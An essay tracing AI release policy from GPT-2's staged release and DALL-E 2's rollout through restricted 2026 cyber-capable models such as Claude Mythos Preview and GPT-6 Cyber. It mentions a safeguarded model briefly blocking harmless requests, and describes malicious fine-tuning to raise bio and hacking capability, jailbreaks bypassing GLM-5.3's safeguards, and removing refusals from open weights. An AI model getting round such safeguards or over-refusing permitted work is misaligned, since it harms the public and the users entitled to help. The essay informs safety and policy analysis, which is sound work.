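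Some information gets out however carefully a developer limits access. Shevlane compared a user to an alien who drives a car for the first time and learns something about how cars work without seeing a blueprint. Anyone who uses a model also learns that such a model is possible, and Connor Leahy complained that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave away the same information. A developer can avoid this only by keeping the model's abilities secret, and then nobody outside can use it.

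## 2022: the labs' lessons from deployment and the rival releases

By March 2022 OpenAI had run the GPT-3 API for almost two years and could see how its customers tried to misuse a language model, whereas in 2019 it mostly had to guess. It published what it had learned in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The eight authors included Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, who were both on the policy team during GPT-2's staged release.

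### The misuse OpenAI feared and the misuse it met

OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are organised, often covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It designed its customer rules and abuse-detection systems to counter misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model that writes computer code. It then caught and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

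OpenAI had not foreseen some of this misuse, and had underestimated how much of the rest would occur. Spam was probably a threat it had foreseen but given too little emphasis, because the announcement of GPT-2 had listed it. Racist role-play was not on that 2019 list. The reasoning behind the list was mostly about cheaper ways to deceive people, and it doesn't cover someone acting out a fantasy with a language model, because nobody is being deceived.

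OpenAI also changed its mind about which kind of disinformation to worry about. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. By 2022 it thought short texts that amplify misleading material or draw people to it could be the greater risk. Eric Zelikman had made much the same argument about fake comments in February 2019. If he was right, OpenAI had tested GPT-2 for the lesser danger, since Cornell's studies used news stories and did not cover short comments.

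Propagandists may have used GPT-3 without OpenAI noticing. A propagandist can pass as a marketing firm, and so is harder to spot than someone who sends out thousands of advertisements for a quack remedy. OpenAI gave no figures for each kind of misuse and did not say how many accounts it had examined to find the hundreds it stopped. At the end of the post, it asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

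Even so, the API gave OpenAI much better information about misuse than it had in 2019, when the company watched public forums for signs of it. GPT-3's users sent every prompt to OpenAI's servers.

In the post, OpenAI also admitted to mistakes. It had initially thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it had filtered out toxic training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. It had also been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. AI Dungeon seems to be an example of both problems, though OpenAI did not mention the game.

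### What OpenAI could not measure

OpenAI found that the many published tests of language models for bias and toxicity often missed the problems it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations. Others grouped every kind of harm together as toxicity. Many used multiple-choice questions, although the API's customers mostly wanted the model to write. The tests also tended to leave out erotic content, which OpenAI had found correlated with misuse.

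OpenAI therefore built its own classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect erotica, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It used them to check outputs and to filter the training data of later models. It warned that such filtering can introduce its own biases.

The models' effects on society were harder to measure than the text they produced. OpenAI had run several internal studies, which "often raised more questions than answers." It thought language models might already be affecting the labour market significantly. It knew of copywriters who had become far more productive and of some jobs lost and created, but it could not say what the net effect was. OpenAI believed its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, which is plausible, but the post included no comparison that would test this. It said it was exploring ways to publish statistics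 on safety incidents that year, which would at least have let outsiders see how common each kind of misuse was.

OpenAI found that work done for safety could also help its business, which bears on the old dispute about whether it restricted its models for safety or for money. Developers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow users' intentions, to the original model. OpenAI said it had developed InstructGPT with no commercial aim, for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Limits on the number of requests, which it had introduced against spam, also helped customers control their spending. Safety and profit had likewise favoured the same decision about GPT-3's weights. OpenAI acknowledged exceptions, such as fully automated copywriting, which may be good for the people who publish the text but bad for those who have to read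 through it.

### The joint practices of June 2022

In 2019 OpenAI had recommended that laboratories talk to one another before publishing. On 2 June 2022 it issued joint advice with two companies that also sold access to language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs. AI21 was the start-up that had kept its public text generator to GPT-2's size in 2019. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) called the recommendations preliminary and grouped them under three aims:

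- **Prohibit misuse.** Providers should publish rules against harms such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and forbid high-risk uses such as classifying people by race or other protected characteristics. They should enforce the rules, for example with content filters, limits on requests, monitoring, and approval of applications before launch.
- **Reduce unintended harm.** Providers should evaluate their models thoroughly, try to remove bias from the training data, and document the weaknesses that remain, such as a tendency to write insecure code.
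- **Work with other people.** Providers should seek advice from people with varied backgrounds, publish what they learn about misuse, and treat the workers who review a model's output decently. A worker should be able to refuse a particular task, for instance.

OpenAI had already done most of what the practices list under the first aim with GPT-3. The companies hoped the advice would be useful however a developer released its model, but the enforcement measures depend heavily on keeping the model on the developer's servers. The practices don't set a test that a model must pass before launch. They also don't commit a company to warn its rivals about a coming release, a commitment that would have been closer to what OpenAI wanted in 2019.

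Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all supplied statements of support, as did John Bansemer of Georgetown's CSET. Anthropic noted that language models had "significant inherent safety issues". Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the most reserved of the published statements. He commended the companies for a first step, but wanted academics, civil society and more of the industry to help write detailed norms. He added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. Three companies had written rules for an industry in which they competed, and however sensible the rules were, the people subject to them had little say. Shevlane had faced the same difficulty in January.

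### DALL-E 2: one model, more and more users

OpenAI applied its approach most visibly to DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. As with GPT-3, OpenAI widened access by admitting more users to a single system, which it kept on its own servers. When DALL-E 2 was announced, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s DALL-E 2 image generator creates fantastic images from text-based descriptions* (2022) reported that OpenAI would not open-source the model but was encouraging researchers to sign up to test it.

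| Date in 2022 | Who could use it | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| February | 23 outside researchers looking for flaws | Testing |
| 6 April | About 400 people, including OpenAI staff | Non-commercial use; OpenAI asked users not to share realistic images that included faces |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from a waiting list | The same |
| About 21 June | The same growing group | Sharing realistic faces of invented people; no uploads of real faces |
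| 20 July | One million more people, invited over several weeks | Commercial use, with extra images for sale |
| 19 September | The same group | Uploading and editing real faces, with the person's consent |
| Late September | Anyone who signed up; more than 1.5 million active users | The same |
| 3 November | Developers, through an API; more than 3 million users in all | Building the model into other products |

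The dates come from OpenAI's announcements and press reports at the time. A timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates several early steps about a month earlier and gives the size of the first group as 200 people, a figure that may exclude OpenAI's staff.

Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that one of the main suggestions from the 23 outside testers was to limit the first release to trusted users, which OpenAI did. This was more careful than the launch of GPT-3, when companies were building products on the model while scholars were still examining it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team had told the same reporter in 2021 that this order might have to change for future models.

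Before anyone outside OpenAI used DALL-E 2, the company also removed violent and sexual images from the training data so that the model would be less able to produce them. According to Vox, filtering out sexual images made DALL-E 2 produce fewer images of women in general, and OpenAI found no solution without drawbacks.

The best figures on misuse came in May, when OpenAI reported that users had made more than 3 million images (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). Less than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of the rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags and closed the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and roughly 450 confirmed violations.

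The low rate of confirmed violations was a good reason to admit another thousand people a week, but a weak guide to how a million would behave. OpenAI had chosen the first users because it trusted them, and they risked losing access that many others wanted if they broke the rules. The rate also excludes violations that nobody flagged. In September, DALL-E 2 reached 2 million images a day, which at the same rate could include up to 300 confirmed violations daily.

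The rules on faces changed more than once. At first the system blocked only images of political figures, and OpenAI relied on users not to share other realistic faces. In June it told testers that they could share faces of people who did not exist, a change that The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022). Vice quoted OpenAI's reason, which was that the system now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, including celebrities, and refused uploads of human faces. OpenAI had therefore loosened one rule and tightened another on the same day, which it could not have done with the published versions of GPT-2.

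Three months later OpenAI let users upload faces again. In an email that Gizmodo (2022) described, it said it had built new techniques to detect and respond to misuse, and had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent images. The email also passed on requests from users, including a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL-E to show patients their likely results and people who wanted to try on hairstyles or edit family photographs. These were good reasons to want the feature but not evidence that the new filters worked, and the email as Gizmodo reported it gave no error rate.

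OpenAI did publish one measurement before the July expansion, for a technique that produced a more varied set of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender. In its internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. OpenAI did not give the starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) also cited more accurate filters. The violation rate published in May, when OpenAI had the fewest users, was its most useful evidence about misuse, but neither the July announcement nor those in September and November repeated or updated it.

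Server capacity and competition, as well as safety, affected the pace of release. During the preview, OpenAI limited users to 50 images a day, which Michigan Public (2022) reported was to reduce the strain on its servers. Brundage told Vox that some of OpenAI's researchers were keen to release the model because "others were catching up". He also defended the preview by arguing that there is much a developer can't predict without contact with the real world. The reporter replied that many of the problems, such as bias, were already well known, so finding them again was a poor reason to launch. The reporter was right about bias, since OpenAI did not need 400 users to learn that the model drew stereotyped lawyers and flight attendants. Brundage was right about unexpected uses, since OpenAI might not have guessed that a surgeon would want to upload faces.

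OpenAI also warned in its document on the model's risks that even if the preview did no direct harm, it might lead other developers to invest more in similar systems, an effect that a developer can't reverse.

### Four other ways to release a model

On 3 May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, and offered the weights to researchers. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that paid APIs had left full research access to a few rich laboratories. Other researchers could not find out how and why the models worked, which slowed efforts to fix them. Connor Leahy had defended EleutherAI's open models in much the same way.

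Meta restricted downloads of the largest model to groups such as academic researchers and people affiliated with government or civil society, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). *OPT* (2022), the technical paper, states that a non-commercial licence covered the smaller versions as well. IEEE Spectrum quoted the paper's judgement that the technology was still "premature for commercial deployment". By then, OpenAI had been selling GPT-3 for nearly two years. Joelle Pineau, one of the leaders of Meta's AI research, acknowledged that teams inside Meta also wanted to use the model commercially. She thought that the wider research community, rather than closed laboratories, should scrutinise it.

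Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reports that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access to the model by 26 July, and that Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries. About 300 of these were universities and 80 were industrial research laboratories. One approved university may account for many individual requests, so the figures don't give an acceptance rate. They show that a developer could vet researchers on a much larger scale than the Grover team had in 2019, when it shared its largest model with just over 30 groups.

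Each approved group could study OPT-175B's internals and fine-tune it, which made it far more useful for some research than GPT-3's API. But each group could also pass its copy on to others. Solaiman considers gates on downloadable models unreliable because researchers in the same circles share things and the developer can't watch them all. She still thinks a gate has some value as a barrier.

BigScience, a research community of more than 1,000 people, built the multilingual language model BLOOM in the open. More than 30 working groups dealt with everything from the training data to the carbon footprint. BigScience published the weights for anyone to download and tried to control how they were used through a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which forbids certain uses of the model.

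A licence gives honest users a clear rule and gives the owner grounds to sue anyone who breaks it. But the owner has to discover the violation first, and people can run a downloaded model privately. Solaiman adds that going to court takes time and money. A volunteer research community would struggle to sue a spammer in another country, so BLOOM's restrictions probably depended mostly on users' goodwill.

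Google described its image generator Imagen in a research paper but let nobody outside the company use it. Shevlane would call this selective disclosure. It prevented outsiders from misusing Google's copy, but the paper could still help a rival build an equivalent. Google also gave up the chance to learn from outside users. OpenAI's experience suggests that this chance is valuable, since OpenAI had guessed wrong about what GPT-3's users would do. Solaiman points out that only the developer can study a fully closed model. The examples a developer publishes may also be selective, since it can avoid showing how its model depicts people by displaying only animals or human silhouettes.

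Stability AI had planned a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. The model had a RAIL licence and a safety filter, which researchers found worked mainly against sexual images and did little to block violence and gore.

| Model | Who could use it | Who could alter it | What the developer could revoke |
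|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | At first about 400 people; from late September, anyone who signed up | OpenAI | Any feature, any account, or the whole service |
| OPT-175B | Researchers whom Meta approved, for non-commercial work | The same researchers | Later approvals; it had no technical means of recalling a copy |
| BLOOM | Anyone with suitable hardware who accepted the licence | The same people | No copies; it could take legal action over forbidden uses |
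| Imagen | People inside Google | Google | Outsiders had no access to revoke |
| Stable Diffusion | At first, users of the hosted version; after the leak, anyone who found the weights | At first, the developers; after the leak, anyone with the weights | The hosted service, but no copies |

The labs' choices affected one another. When OpenAI let DALL-E users edit real faces again in September, people were already using Stable Diffusion to make the pornographic fakes that OpenAI had wanted to prevent, as Gizmodo noted. OpenAI did not cite this as a reason for lifting its ban, but the ban had lost much of its power to prevent harm and still hindered honest users, such as the surgeon who couldn't show patients their results. OpenAI had faced the same problem with GPT-2 once the Brown students published their copy.

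The comparison somewhat understates the effect of OpenAI's controls, because some people will misuse whatever tool is easiest to use. If a website with millions of users edited any face on request, people who would never install a model on their own computers could make fakes. Restrictions on DALL-E 2 could still stop those people.

### Solaiman's gradient

People called both Imagen and DALL-E 2 closed, although the public could not use Imagen and three million people were using DALL-E 2 by November. In 2023, Solaiman, who had led the report on GPT-2 and then moved to Hugging Face, distinguished such cases with a six-level gradient from fully closed to fully open.

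At the closed end, outsiders can't use any part of the system and may not know that it exists. Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher belong here. The next level is gradual or staged release, with GPT-2 as her main example. She thinks substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years, so Stability AI's 12 days would have been too short even if they had gone to plan.

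Hosted access, the third level, suits people without technical skills. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of 2022, is an example. API access, the fourth level, allows more systematic research, but it can also reveal what the developer has kept private. For instance, EleutherAI's testing software helped people work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered.

A downloadable model may still come without other parts of the system, such as the training data. A fully open system, such as BLOOM, GPT-Neo or GPT-J, includes all the parts, with at least basic documentation.

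A developer can offer a hosted model, an API or a download to everyone or only to people it has approved, so the decision to restrict who gets access is separate from the choice of what to offer. DALL-E 2 was a hosted model open only to approved users in April, and by October it was open to everyone. OPT-175B could be downloaded, but only by approved users. This distinction may be the most useful part of the scheme, because debates about openness often confuse how much of a system people get with how many people get it.

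Solaiman also separates the model from the other things a developer might release. Evaluation results and descriptions of the training data help outsiders judge risks, while training code and the exact settings help them build a copy. The training data itself helps with both, but a developer could publish most of the material useful for judging risks and withhold the material useful for copying. OpenAI did something like this in 2019 when it published samples from GPT-2 and kept the training code private.

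The scale has some awkward features. It treats staged release as a level, although staged release is a schedule. Solaiman classifies each system by its first release, so GPT-2 is listed as "staged" even though anyone can now download it. BLOOM counts as fully open even though its licence forbids some uses, because the scale measures availability rather than legal permission.

Within these limits, Solaiman's charts of releases from 2018 to 2022 show that language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, while larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind kept the most systems fully closed, and OpenAI most often restricted access without closing it entirely. The most open systems usually came from small organisations whose founders had wanted openness from the start. OPT-175B and BLOOM were more open than most large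 models, but Solaiman could not yet tell whether they would put pressure on the companies that kept their models closed.

She did not say which level suits which model. Developers would still have to judge what content to block and who should get access, and she noted that ideas of acceptable content differ between cultures. She wanted people outside the companies to take part in these decisions, and she wanted regulators to require documentation and audits for high-risk releases. Enforcement would first need an agreed definition of a responsible release, which no body had the authority to set.

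## 2023 to 2026: restricted release up to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

After ChatGPT's success, companies that kept their weights private mostly stopped withholding their models from the public. Their routine, as The Decoder describes it, was to secure a model and then ship it. Before a launch, a company had testers attack the model, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and published a long document on its abilities and faults. Then it sold the model to almost anyone through an app and an API. Other developers kept publishing weights, including Meta with its Llama models and later the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

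### OpenAI's test before gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They were its first open language models since GPT-2, which it had begun releasing in 2019 before thoroughly testing what people could do by fine-tuning it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it as an attacker might, a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning.

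The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them by trial and error, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's safety rules require stronger precautions. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), on most of the biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

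OpenAI therefore compared gpt-oss both with a fixed threshold and with what people could already download. It had relied on the second comparison for the full GPT-2 in November 2019. That comparison becomes easier to pass each time a rival publishes a stronger model. Neither comparison accounts for better fine-tuning methods that someone may invent later, and OpenAI can't recall the weights if that happens. The test was still much more demanding than anything OpenAI did before releasing GPT-2, since few abusers have training tools as good as OpenAI's.

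### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a computer or crash it. Defenders need the same skills, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

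Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme that gave defenders access to the model. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud service, so they did not receive the weights.

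The announcement gave much more concrete evidence than OpenAI's had in 2019. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg's code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The developers of all three have since fixed these flaws.

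Earlier models could also find flaws but were much worse at exploiting them. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

Anthropic could not publish most of its findings without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of a report. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had that exact text in April. This partly solves a problem that Hugh Zhang had raised about GPT-2, that a laboratory could make large claims and withhold the evidence. Readers still cannot check anything until the flaws are repaired.

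The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos and tested it independently. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, whereas no model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI acknowledged that its test systems had almost none of the defences that real systems have. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared success in these tests to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He called Mythos "a big deal" but did not expect a catastrophe.

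The phrase "too dangerous to release" also returned. Scientific American, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) and Nature's *Too dangerous to release* all attributed that judgement to Anthropic, although the company's announcement does not use the phrase. They were more accurate than the 2019 headlines, because Anthropic had warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread and had ruled out a general release of this model.

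Nature asked in its feature whether Mythos was the start of a "restricted-AI era". Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET, a former member of OpenAI's board, expected it to be the first of a series. In April, TIME was already describing restricted access as a trend that included biology. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice about the TIME article, names a second restricted model, GPT-Rosalind.

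### June 2026: a public version, then a government ban

Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June it began selling Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5 to the vetted partners who already had the Preview. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes product manager Dianne Na Penn as saying the company now felt more confident in its guardrails.

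Fable 5 was Mythos with several layers of safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Users were notified of the switch unless the request seemed to involve distillation. AI researchers objected strongly to the undisclosed switches, which could leave someone comparing models unaware of which one had answered.

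Anthropic said that in early use at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. This is reassuring for ordinary customers, most of whom presumably never ask about exploits, but it doesn't show how many attackers got past the safeguards or how often the filter stopped honest security work. Penn acknowledged that the model would at first block some harmless requests.

A few days later, Anthropic took both models offline after President Trump issued a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, and that only customers approved by the administration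 could use it. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an order that set up government vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished working out the process.

OpenAI complied but said it did not want this kind of arrangement to become "the long-term default". It said Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) also quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, as saying that almost nobody in his industry believed there was "any factual basis" for the action against Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of research on the model by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, and found no risk that other public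 models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose.

In 2022 Toby Shevlane suggested that governments could share decisions about access with developers. The government did so in June 2026, but it decided about particular models and customers before it had a settled procedure. Fable 5 was still unavailable on 26 June. Anthropic later brought it back, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions updates to both Fable and Mythos by the end of November.

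### OpenAI's vetted users

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for security work, only to vetted researchers and organisations. GPT-5.5-Cyber soon followed, and in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made it more capable and more permissive, and that it beat Mythos 5 on key tests. Vetted users therefore got a model that refused less, while everyone else used the ordinary one.

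OpenAI kept this division with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". Two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

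On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that it went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised work such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. OpenAI planned to admit all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks, and gave them immediate access to the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. As with DALL-E 2, it was widening access by admitting more people to the same system, but with much stricter limits on who could apply.

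Anthropic had moved towards the same arrangement a month earlier. On 6 October it divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers and blocked fewer requests from people who qualified. Members of Project Glasswing moved to a tier called Specialized Access. In April, Anthropic had written that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like this one, but in October it was still running the programme itself.

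### How the new cases differ from GPT-2

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Samples of text and a list of possible misuses | Thousands of real software flaws, some with working exploits | With GPT-6 Cyber, working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux |
| Outside checks | Partner researchers, after the announcement | AISI, with early access; developers who repaired the flaws | Mozilla, which rated 81 flaws in Firefox as high severity |
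| What the developer withheld | The weights of the larger versions, the training code and most of the data | The whole model, except from partners | The full cyber capabilities; the public could use the rest of Astra |
| Who got access | A few research groups | About 50 organisations | Vetted security customers |
| Who chose them | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How long it lasted | Almost nine months | Nine weeks, until Fable 5; full cyber use stayed restricted | Still in force in November 2026 |
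| What ended it | Little visible misuse and a small gap between versions | New safeguards, for the public version | It had not ended |

The most important difference is the kind of harm. Shevlane and Dafoe had pointed out that developers can repair a software flaw but not the social habits that fake text exploits, so a delay helps much more when a model finds software flaws. Glasswing's partners could start checking their own code on the first day, whereas in 2019 most organisations had nothing obvious to do while OpenAI held GPT-2 back.

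Anthropic had also given outsiders access to its model before the announcement, which OpenAI had not done for researchers in 2019. But Glasswing gave organisations the model mainly to secure their own systems, whereas OpenAI's partners in 2019 had studied the model itself. A university group that wanted to investigate how Mythos worked or why it failed was therefore no better off than it would have been in 2019. Nature pointed out that scientists in general could lose out if the best models stay restricted, since they can't study or build on a system they can't use.

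None of the new cases ended with a release of the weights. In 2019 the delay was a step toward open release. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were deciding how many of a model's abilities each group of customers could use, and they could reverse a decision if it went wrong. However, Nature noted reports that unauthorized users had already gained access to Mythos.

### "Scare, hype, release"

The launch of Fable 5 renewed accusations of hype. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that three people who worked on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had since moved to Anthropic. He accused them of using the same tactic for seven years, which he summed up as "Scare, hype, release." Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement, and two months later anyone could buy a model that had supposedly been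 too dangerous to release.

Marcus was right about the people and the incentive. Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. In April, Fortune (2026) had reported that some analysts saw such limited releases as marketing. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was at least "a PR success". He added that security officers and the companies that sell to them also gain from stressing how bad things could get.

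But the public version in June sent requests about hacking to a weaker model, while the unrestricted version that Anthropic had withheld in April remained available only to vetted partners. Marcus also noted that the world had not ended, but this would have been true even if the restriction had worked.

The stronger reply is that by 2026 there was evidence against which to check claims that a model was too dangerous to release. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build buzz, "but in this case I expect their caution is warranted". Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main developers of Linux, used to receive obviously wrong AI-written reports of security flaws. Around early March, he said, "the world switched", and the reports became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending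 hours a day on AI-generated reports.

These accounts come from people with no evident stake in Anthropic's success, and they support its claim that AI had changed security work. But the reports they describe arrived before Mythos was public, so other models must have produced most of them, which makes the accounts weaker support for withholding Mythos in particular. Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, already on sale, had a strong reputation for finding flaws. A large share of Swire's colleagues thought Mythos was roughly what they had expected, and in June Axios reported that researchers could find many of the same bugs without it. Aisle, a security company promoting its own product, claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests.

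As with GPT-2, a warning can be true and still benefit the company that gives it. Later events make it less plausible that the warning was purely a publicity stunt. On 30 November, Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. The company wanted to move staff to safety work and protect its weights better. Amodei wrote that the setbacks had caused "costly delays". The report came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company had already gained much of whatever it could from the publicity, but it now had shareholders who would notice the cost.

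### How much time restriction buys

Restricting a closed model becomes mostly ineffective once anyone can download an equally capable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long that takes. AISI runs the same hacking tests on open and closed models to find which closed models each open one matches. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

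The gap for Mythos Preview fell within that range. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks for further security checks, KrASIA reported. Until then, only selected partners and verified users could use the model's most sensitive functions. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets people do almost anything with them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An open-weight developer had in effect revived staged release, over about two weeks rather than the nine months OpenAI had taken.

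A little under five months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's own analysis of a test of exploits for Google's Chrome browser, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference, 12% against 14%, could easily be due to chance. GPT-2 had kept its lead over public copies for slightly longer, a little over six months.

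A single test doesn't show that the two models are equal in general. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but it gains nothing by admitting that a free model nearly matches its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that the models Anthropic had been preparing for "have now arrived". In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. People who have the weights don't need tricks, because they can alter the model to refuse less while keeping most of its normal abilities.

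By then, after five months, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But a developer has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it, and in April Scientific American reported that 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired. Other flaws had not been found at all. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had helped it write exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, even though the Linux Foundation had been able to examine the kernel with Mythos since the spring.

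Repairs can also help attackers for a while, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model combined the two into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. Users therefore have less time than before to install updates, however long the developers of the best models wait to release those models.

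In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that restriction had the priorities backwards. Attackers could already run GLM-5.2 without any company seeing what they did, while defenders could not get Mythos. He expected criminals to start selling access to open models, as they already sell malicious software, which would spare their customers the cost of the hardware. His objection is strongest against the government's ban in June, which took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders for two weeks. It applies less well to Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations a better tool than attackers had. But most defenders, including small companies and hospitals, were not among the 50 and had to rely on others to fix the software they used.

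In December the leading open-weight developers were still deciding for themselves how much to publish. On 3 December DeepSeek released a summary of its policy on serious risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes its three levels:

| Level | Which models | Publication of the weights |
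|---|---|---|
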